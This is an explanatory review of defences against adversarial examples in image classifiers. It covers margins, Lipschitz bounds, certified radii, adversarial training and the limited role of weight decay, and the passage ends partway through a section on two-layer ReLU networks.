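# Norm penalties, Lipschitz bounds and margin requirements as defences against adversarial examples

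## Adversarial examples, margins and the Lipschitz constant

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the best-studied case, image recognition, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly misclassifies the altered copy. Many proposed defences restrain the network by penalising the size of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), deleting some of those weights, limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes, or requiring a clear gap between the score of the right class and the scores of the rest. Understanding why some of these defences work and others do not requires two quantities, the margin and the Lipschitz constant, and an inequality that relates them.

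The name "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched numerically for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image and network they tried. Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half of the classifications correct, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large left none correct. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different data, also misclassified many of the altered images, though less reliably.

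Models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem that is still "largely unsolved".

### Budgets and norms

Before testing a defence, researchers must define what counts as a slight change to an input. They set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers, and a digital image is such a list, with values usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

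Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The customary budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and 0.5 in ℓ2. These budgets allow quite different changes, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and if all of them move by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

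A norm also only approximates how similar two images look to a person. Rando and colleagues describe robustness within a norm ball (the set of all inputs within the budget) as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that is robust within the ball may still fail when someone shifts the whole picture sideways by a pixel, a change that can be very large in either norm.

### Margins and slopes

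A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The output margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For a correctly classified image, this is the length of the smallest successful perturbation.

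Robustness is a matter of the input margin. The output margin is what a network actually computes, and ordinary training already tends to enlarge it. How much a large output margin is worth depends on how steeply the logits can change as the input moves, and the Lipschitz constant L measures that steepness. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change. If F(x) stands for the list of logits at input x, then for any two inputs

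‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The global Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of inputs. A local constant covers only the pairs inside some region, such as a small ball around one image, so it is never larger than the global constant.

For a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. The common penalty called weight decay shrinks the Frobenius norm. Between such layers, most networks apply a function like the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and never moves two points further apart. A change that passes through several layers can therefore grow by at most the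 product of their spectral norms.

Szegedy and colleagues already explained the fragility of networks in this way. They calculated a bound for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and got values between 2.75 and 11. Each value is modest, but their product is about 793,000. This bound would allow an input change of length 0.001 to move the output by nearly 800. The real network may be less sensitive, because it reaches the bound only if each layer's output lies in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that such examples exist. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, and several later defences build on this idea.

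### How far a prediction is safe

How small is small enough? The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Let a be the logit of the correct class and b the logit of any rival. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the two logits change by Δa and Δb. The gap a − b then changes by Δa − Δb. For any two numbers,

(Δa − Δb)² ≤ 2(Δa² + Δb²),

since the right side exceeds the left by (Δa + Δb)², which cannot be negative. Take square roots. The gap changes by at most √2 times √(Δa² + Δb²), and that root is no larger than the length of the change to the whole list of logits, which is at most L‖δ‖. So the gap shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, whichever rival the attacker aims for, and the correct class stays on top as long as

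‖δ‖ < output margin / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the attacker lowers the correct logit and raises the rival logit by equal amounts. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the inequality in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The right-hand side is a certificate, which is a proof for one input that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes no more computation than running the network once.

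Any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L gives a valid radius, though a looser bound gives a shorter one. As Tsuzuku and colleagues set out, the radius from an upper bound is at most the radius from the true global constant, which is at most the radius from the local constant, which is at most the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation. An estimate of L that is too small gives a false certificate, a mistake that researchers have found in working certification software.

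Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) make a good argument for local constants in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They point out that an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Its global constant would reflect only the transitions, so it would not be useful for an image in the middle of a flat region. Their guarantee bounds the slope of the difference between two logits inside a ball of radius R around the input. It is valid only up to R, because the slope might be steeper outside the ball, so they choose the R that gives the best result. In their experiments, the local bounds on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. They worked out the bound for networks with one hidden layer, but noted that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

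### Why the ratio matters

Hein and Andriushchenko show that for linear classifiers the formula gives the true distance to the boundary, not just a lower bound. Suppose that an input has two coordinates and that the classifier's score is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, with a positive score meaning one class and a negative score the other. The weights (3, 4) have Euclidean length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score can change by at most 5 per unit of distance. The input (2, 1) has a score of 10 and therefore lies at distance 10/5 = 2 from the boundary. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), where the score is zero. The formula needs no factor of √2 here because the single score corresponds to the difference between two logits. The distance also depends on the norm. If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to the same amount, the ℓ∞ case, the divisor is 3 + 4 = 7 and the distance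 is only about 1.43.

Doubling the weights to (6, 8) raises the score at (2, 1) to 20 and the slope to 10. The distance to the boundary is still 2, even though the higher score looks like a more confident classification. Halving the weights wouldn't change the distance either.

Multiplying all of a deep network's logits by a constant has the same effect. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make this point in *LiST* about temperature scaling, a standard procedure that divides a trained network's logits by one number so that its stated confidence better matches its accuracy. The division changes the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the certified radius does not change. Because robustness depends on the ratio of the two, a method that changes one may not improve robustness if the other changes in proportion. For example, a penalty that shrinks the weights can also shrink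 the output margin, and a loss function that rewards a larger output margin can produce one by enlarging the weights.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, compares two networks on a single CIFAR-10 image. One is a ResNet-56 trained without any constraint on its slope. The other is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its output never changes by more than its input does. The ResNet's output margin at the image is 10.2, but it falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the inequality above requires an output margin of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

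The gap between the two networks' input margins is at least as large as these figures suggest. The ResNet's prediction has already failed at a distance of 0.07, so its input margin is at most 0.07, while the other network's prediction cannot fail within 0.24. The inequality also implies that the ResNet's local Lipschitz constant near this image is at least 103, because the network loses an output margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07. One image proves nothing about averages, but it shows that an output margin alone is not evidence of robustness.

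### Training and testing with attacks

The main rival to these methods does not touch the Lipschitz constant directly. Adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put into its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trains the network on inputs that an attack has already perturbed. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

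minimise over the weights: average over the training data of [ maximum over all δ within the budget of loss(x + δ) ].

Finding the inner maximum is an attack on the model, which Mądry and colleagues approximate with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves the point back to the edge before continuing.

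PGD may not find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with higher loss. Brau and colleagues note that training with PGD minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so it comes with no guarantee.

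Adversarial training still works. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 46% under PGD, which was high for the time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered images, about six percentage points more. Across all the CIFAR-10 models at that budget, accuracy on unaltered images is on average 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

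Scores like 75.28% are empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attacks that were tried. They are therefore only as reliable as those attacks. A defence can make a weak model look robust by hiding the gradients that attacks follow, which is known as gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference of that year and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six completely and the other one in part. Some defences hid gradients deliberately, for instance by inserting a step with no usable derivative, and others did so by accident. The paper also lists warning signs of masking: a single large gradient step beats many small ones, an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it, or an attacker with an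 unlimited budget still fails on some images.

Rescaling the logits can produce gradient masking. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the logits are multiplied by a large enough constant, that probability rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic. The gradient then rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, although the classifier's decisions and the distance to every boundary are unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was almost useless against the original model, but became effective once they divided the logits by a constant.

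Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test. It combines four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss that rescaling does not affect; FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. With the version that needs slightly more computation, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes such evaluations as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) finds frequent flaws in how researchers test attacks.

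### Two bounds on the true value

The quantity everyone wants is the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that no perturbation within the budget can overturn. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, as Chiron and colleagues note, which in practice puts it out of reach for large networks. What researchers can measure lies on either side of it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

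Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because the certified radius may be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. Empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound because an attack may miss a perturbation that exists. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties. A network may be very hard to mislead without there being any way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny.

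Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, the best available attack makes it misclassify 300 of those, and certificates cover 400 of the other 600. The true robust accuracy at that budget is then between 40% and 60%, and the status of the remaining 200 images is unknown. A better attack might lower the upper bound, and a tighter estimate of L might raise the lower bound, without any change to the network.

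## Weight decay and other penalties on the size of the weights

The simplest way to restrain a network is to add a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Two such penalties are common. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights and λ is a constant that the developer chooses, training minimises one of these sums:

L2: average loss + (λ/2) · (w₁² + w₂² + …)

L1: average loss + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

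The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the weight matrices. It is usually called weight decay because each training step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, where η is the step size, in addition to the usual gradient update. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, both common settings for image classifiers, a step removes 0.005% of each weight. The L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, however small the weight is, which drives many weights to zero.

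Smaller weights make a model's scores less sensitive to changes in the input, but they also shrink the scores, so a penalty helps only if it moves the decision boundary.

### Linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, we can calculate the effect of a penalty exactly. A classifier with score w·x + b and labels y = +1 or −1 is right when y·(w·x + b) is positive. An attacker with budget ε can lower this quantity by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, the largest change in score that an input change of size 1 can produce. The dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weights for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. In the earlier example with weights (3, 4), an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from both coordinates of the input (2, 1) and lowers its score from 10 to 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 6.5.

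If the loss falls as the score improves, the worst case is simply the loss at the lowest score the attacker can reach:

worst-case loss = loss( y·(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\* ).

Adversarial training of a linear classifier does not require a search for an attack, because the worst-case loss can be written down directly. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) does this for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The L1 penalty uses the same sum, so adversarial training of a linear classifier is training with a weight penalty, except that the penalty is inside the loss rather than added to it.

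Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an equivalence for a penalty outside the loss. A support vector machine is, in its basic form, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − y · score). In the notation of *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011), with δₘ for the change to the m-th training example, these two problems are equivalent:

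minimise over w and b: λ‖w‖ + Σ hinge(xₘ)

minimise over w and b: [ maximum, over all changes with Σ‖δₘ‖\* ≤ λ, of Σ hinge(xₘ − δₘ) ]

The hinge loss rises by at most 1 for each unit the score falls, so the attacker can add at most λ‖w‖ to the total loss. The attacker can add exactly that much by applying the whole allowed perturbation to one example whose hinge loss is already positive. Such an example always exists when no linear classifier can separate the data perfectly.

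The attacker in this theorem has one budget for the whole training set, whereas the usual attacker can change every example by up to ε. Under the usual attack, the worst-case total hinge loss over n examples is at most the ordinary loss plus nε‖w‖. The two are equal only if no example has a score above the hinge's threshold of 1, so a penalty of nε‖w‖ overstates the damage to examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin.

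Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made a similar point in 2014 in favour of adversarial training. They suggested that adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model's predictions are confident enough. They also reported that an L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer of a network left it with 5% error on its own training data. Galloway and colleagues object that this was a single trial on a network of unreported design. They add that the penalty fades only for predictions that are confident and correct, which requires a small ε.

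### How a penalty moves the boundary

Rescaling a linear classifier's weights does not move its boundary, but Galloway and colleagues explain why penalising the size of the weights can still have an effect. The score equals ‖w‖ · d(x), where d(x) is the signed distance from the input to the boundary, so the norm of the weights sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between distances.

Suppose two examples each lie at distance 1 from the boundary, one on the correct side and one on the wrong side. If ‖w‖ = 10, the misclassified example has more than 20,000 times as much influence on the next training step as the other. If ‖w‖ = 0.1, their influence is nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48. Strong decay keeps ‖w‖ small, so all examples have similar influence and training mainly separates the averages of the two classes. With weak decay, the boundary depends mainly on the few examples that are hard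 to fit. Adversarial training instead subtracts ε from every distance, without changing how sharply influence varies with distance.

They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, using an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. They attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack against a linear classifier, so gradient masking is not a concern. The first row below is the result Goodfellow and colleagues had published.

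| Training method | Error on unaltered digits | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 penalty, weights started at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 3.25, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Training on FGSM examples | about 4% | about 29% |

At about the same error on unaltered digits, the L1 penalty gave an error under attack 21 points lower than the L2 penalty did, as expected for an attack measured in ℓ∞. A much stronger L1 penalty (λ = 32) reduced this error to 25%. But strong L1 penalties and FGSM training both left the classifier relying on a few pixels, and an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting a small number of them to full brightness. The classifier with the L2 penalty held up reasonably well against both attacks. So even for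 a linear classifier, a penalty that protects against changes measured in one norm may leave the model exposed to changes measured in another.

### Why the equivalence fails in deep networks

The weights of a linear classifier are its slope, but the slope of a deep network at an input depends on the product of many layers' weights and on which ReLUs are active there. The size of the weights therefore only loosely determines the slope of a deep network.

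One problem is that rescaling the weights can shrink a network's Lipschitz constant without changing any of its decisions. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a ReLU network without biases (the constants that layers usually add to their outputs), multiplying the weights in all l layers by a positive number λ therefore multiplies the logits by λ to the power l, as Galloway and colleagues note. Halving every weight in a ten-layer network of this kind divides both the logits and the Lipschitz constant by 1,024.

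Scale can also move between layers. Suppose two neighbouring layers have Frobenius norms of 4 and 1. Halving the first layer's weights and doubling the second's makes both norms 2 without changing the function the network computes. The sum of squares falls from 17 to 8, so a lower penalty doesn't prove that the classifier has changed.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, makes this worse. For each unit it takes the values h over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, give the formula as

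γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β,

where training sets γ and β, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the weights just before this step shrink by half, then h, μ and σ all shrink by half, and the output stays the same apart from the small effect of c. Decay on those weights changes neither the scores nor the slopes. It can still matter indirectly, because it raises the effective learning rate and because most networks have some layers without batch normalisation.

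Even without these two problems, weight decay acts on the wrong norm, shrinking the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm. If a 100×100 matrix has a Frobenius norm of 1, the squares of its 100 singular values add up to 1. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, is then 0.1 if they are all equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. Over ten such layers, the product of the spectral norms could range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 for the same L2 penalty. Where a network falls in that range depends on how much training concentrates the weight in a few directions.

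### Weight decay without adversarial training

The evidence that weight decay makes an ordinary network robust is poor. This claim is easy to confuse with the claim that weight decay improves a network that already gets adversarial training.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained 88 networks of the VGG family, a plain convolutional design, most of them with a weight decay of 0.0005. They attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A VGG-19 with standard training misclassified 10.45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 100% of attacked ones. It also misclassified every attacked training image. The adversarially trained version misclassified 58.92% of attacked test images.

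Weight decay can help when the budget is much smaller and the task is easy. In the 2019 paper on batch normalisation, Galloway and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels. Decay raised accuracy under a 100-step gradient attack from 53.2% to 87.9%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered digits by only about half a point. In networks with batch normalisation on one of the hidden layers, decay raised accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2%. The ℓ∞ budget, however, was 0.1 on images rescaled to unit variance. That is roughly 0.03 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, about a tenth of the customary MNIST budget. Galloway and colleagues state that their tests are not a formal security evaluation.

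Galloway and colleagues made the best-known case for weight decay as a defence in a 2018 paper, where they concluded that it "appears superior to adversarial training". On CIFAR-10, they compared a small four-layer network with 184,800 weights to the much larger, adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Adding decay to the small network usually improved its accuracy under 20-step PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points at ℓ∞ budgets below 16/255. Above that budget, the small network did better without decay, though its accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

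This experiment doesn't support the broad conclusion. Going by the paper's description, both versions of the small network seem to have trained on PGD examples after the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). If so, the 3 to 6 points are the gain from adding weight decay to adversarial training, rather than from using it as a replacement. The small network also overtook the larger one only at budgets above 40/255, which is five times the usual budget.

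The attack was also weak by later standards, because it used PGD on the cross-entropy loss without the other attacks that AutoAttack now combines. Galloway and colleagues point out that decay closely resembles logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large logits directly. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) lists the paper that introduced logit squeezing among those whose defences stronger attacks later broke. This is a reason to treat the measurements for decay as optimistic, although it does not refute them.

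Weight decay has worked better against random disturbances. When Galloway and colleagues swapped 26% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images at random, the small network with decay classified 63.1% correctly, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained network and 15.4% for an ordinary large one.

A theorem in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) suggests why. It covers networks without ReLUs that reconstruct signals from noisy measurements, where the signals lie in a subspace of low dimension s. With weight decay, the error caused by Gaussian noise can get arbitrarily close to σ√s, where σ is the size of the noise, which is about as good as any method can do. Without decay, the network also lets through noise from directions that the training data never used, and in a standard setting its error stays higher. Random noise spreads over all directions, so removing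 the unused ones removes most of the noise. An attacker can put the whole perturbation budget into a direction that the network does use, and the theorem doesn't show that decay protects against this.

Some indirect evidence also comes from classifiers. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that the density of these regions near the data tends to drop late in training, while robustness to adversarial examples improves. In a two-layer network trained on part of MNIST, stronger weight decay made the drop happen earlier. This evidence links decay to robustness only through two correlations, so it is much weaker than a direct test.

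### Weight decay within adversarial training

The second claim has much better support. Adversarially trained networks show robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising late in training while accuracy on unseen attacked images stalls or falls. In an extreme case, the adversarially trained VGG-19 of Xiao and colleagues had an error on attacked images of 0.02% for the training set and 58.92% for the test set. Weight decay is a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, so one would expect it to help here.

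In the clearest test, Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at 8/255, varying only the weight decay. For each setting they trained two networks and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. They attacked it with a strong combination of methods that included parts of AutoAttack. They repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier.

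| Weight decay | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69% | 45.74% | 53.58% |
| 0.00005 | 84.95% | 49.34% | 56.31% |
| 0.0001 | 85.04% | 50.72% | 57.40% |
| 0.0005 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 0.001 | 85.16% | 50.44% | 58.41% |
| 0.005 | 79.47% | 47.61% | 55.10% |

Removing weight decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.06 points. Ten runs with a weight decay of 0.0005 varied by about 0.23 points, so the drop is much larger than chance variation would explain. Without the extra images, the differences between 0.0001 and 0.001 are small enough to ignore, so any sensible amount of decay works and careful tuning gains little.

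Removing weight decay also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6.16 points. With decay of 0.0005, 60% of the images that the network classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, compared with 58% without decay. Most of the lost robust accuracy therefore came from the network classifying worse in general, rather than from its correct predictions becoming easier to overturn. With the extra images, the share of correct predictions that held under attack fell slightly more, from 64% to 60%.

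A fixed λ is always a compromise. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, showed that small values led to robust overfitting, while large values kept the network from fitting the training data. Even the best value from their search, 0.00089, left some overfitting. They proposed recalculating λ at every step:

λ at step t = constant · ‖gradient of the loss‖ / ‖weights‖.

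This keeps the size of the weight updates from the decay in a fixed proportion to the size of those from the data. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the method raised robust accuracy from 45.19% to 50.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.53% to 27.15% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose. Across six datasets, the gains in robust accuracy ranged from half a percentage point to nearly seven.

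The comparison is less impressive next to the table above. Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% on CIFAR-10 from the same network design with ordinary fixed decay, slightly more than the adaptive method. The two groups used different learning-rate schedules and chose the final version of the network differently, and such details seem to matter about as much as the type of decay. Ghiasi and colleagues reached 54.04%, but with a slightly deeper network and a different optimiser. All these figures are far below the 75.28% of today's most robust CIFAR-10 model, which also relies on adversarial training.

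The adaptive method also left smaller weights, with a total norm of 7.11 on CIFAR-10 instead of 35.58, which Ghiasi and colleagues suggest might partly explain the better results. They may be right, but WideResNets normally use batch normalisation, so most of the difference in scale need not affect the network's slopes.

Xiao and colleagues found that the product of the Frobenius norms of all the layers was consistently larger in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. This is evidence against the idea that small weights make a network robust, because adversarial training would then be expected to produce them. Stronger weight decay reduced the product, but the smallest value they recorded with adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² of standard training. They suspect that networks with small weights cannot fit adversarial examples, although they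 have not tested this on a large scale.

Their experiments with stronger decay fit that suspicion. As they raised the decay from 0.001 to 0.009, the error on attacked training images grew. At 0.009 the network learned nothing, and its error on both training and test images was 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Training also failed completely at 0.01. The gap between training and test error was smallest at intermediate values, around 0.003 to 0.007, but a small gap does not show that a network is robust, since a network that guesses has no gap either. Robust accuracy was highest at 0.0005, which was also the best value for Gowal and colleagues.

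Xiao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why decay should limit robust overfitting. They proved an upper bound on the gap between training and test performance under attack. The bound grows with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, and it shrinks as the output margin and the square root of the number of training examples increase. Only the direction of these effects is useful in practice, because the bound exceeds a billion for their CIFAR-10 networks, while the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1.

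## Small weights combined with a margin requirement

A network can satisfy a penalty on its weights simply by shrinking its scores, so a natural repair is to fix a minimum size for the scores. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a network needs only one score N(x), whose sign gives the predicted class. The output margin of an example with label y is then y · N(x). If θ stands for the list of all weights and biases, the combined problem is

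minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y · N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

With a margin requirement, shrinking every weight no longer helps, because some output margin would drop below 1. This fully solves the problem for linear classifiers, but for two-layer networks it can select solutions that are far more vulnerable to adversarial examples than they need to be.

### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with score w·x, the distance from a point to the boundary is its output margin divided by ‖w‖. If every output margin is at least 1, every point is at least 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest ‖w‖ gives the largest guaranteed distance. Choosing w this way gives the support vector machine for linearly separable data.

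Suppose a training set has two points, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. The weight vector (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and gives both points an output margin of 1, so each lies at distance 2 from the boundary. The weight vector (0.4, 0.2) gives the same output margins with a length of 0.447, which raises the distance to 2.24. The points are 4.47 apart, so no classifier that separates them, linear or not, can keep both further than 2.24 from its boundary.

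### Why ordinary training leads to the same problem

Training without a weight penalty also tends towards this problem. The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + e^(−y·N(x))), which stays above zero however large the output margin is. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, enlarging its weights can therefore always lower the loss further. The direction in which the weights grow depends on the training method. Researchers call a preference like this an implicit bias because the training objective doesn't specify it.

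Lyu and Li (2019) identified the preferred direction in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number α multiplies the score by αʰ for some fixed h. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with h equal to the number of layers, and so are two-layer networks with biases only in the hidden layer. The normalised margin of such a network is its smallest output margin on the training data divided by ‖θ‖ʰ. Maximising this margin is equivalent to solving the problem above.

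The normalised margin tends to rise because the loss falls off exponentially. As in linear classifiers with weak decay, growing weights widen the gaps between the output margins, until the examples with the smallest margins determine almost the whole gradient.

The proof splits the movement of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it. Lyu and Li show that a smoothed version of the normalised margin, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖ʰ, never falls once the training loss is below a threshold, and that it rises whenever θ turns. It cannot rise forever, so the turning must become negligible compared with the growth. After rescaling, any direction that θ settles into satisfies

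θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless example i has an output margin of exactly 1,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a θ that meets them and the margin constraints is a KKT point. For a linear classifier, a KKT point is always the best solution. For a deeper network it may not even be a local optimum. With ReLUs, the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

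Lyu and Li cite an earlier proof that minimising the loss with an explicit L2 penalty (weight decay) also leads to the largest normalised margin as the penalty's strength approaches zero.

Lyu and Li also tested whether a larger normalised margin makes a network more robust. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, raising the step size as the loss fell. Between epoch 38 and the end of training, the normalised margin grew 21-fold, while test accuracy slipped from 99.3% to 99.1%. The final network withstood ℓ2 attacks clearly better than the network from epoch 38 on both training and test images, although the two performed almost identically on test images when perturbations were shorter than about 0.2. Most of the improvement came before epoch 935. After that, the normalised margin grew by a further factor of 2.6, but robustness improved little, and at some perturbation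 budgets not at all. Lyu and Li suggest that the local Lipschitz constant may have changed at the same time.

The final training loss was about 10⁻⁸⁸², which implies output margins above 2,000. Margins that large can cause gradient masking, so Lyu and Li had good reason to use the Carlini and Wagner attack, which works directly on the logits. They got similar curves when they varied the attack's settings.

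### Two networks for the same data

The MNIST result compares stages of a single training run, so it does not show whether the same architecture could be much more robust with different weights. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that in some settings it could.

They consider two-layer ReLU networks of any width, N(x) = Σ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), trained with the logistic or exponential loss. There are m training inputs in d dimensions, all of length √d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the theorem requires

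m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Each class must also contain at least a fixed fraction c of the examples.

A robust network for such data has one hidden neuron per example. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, it uses

wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1, vⱼ = yⱼ.

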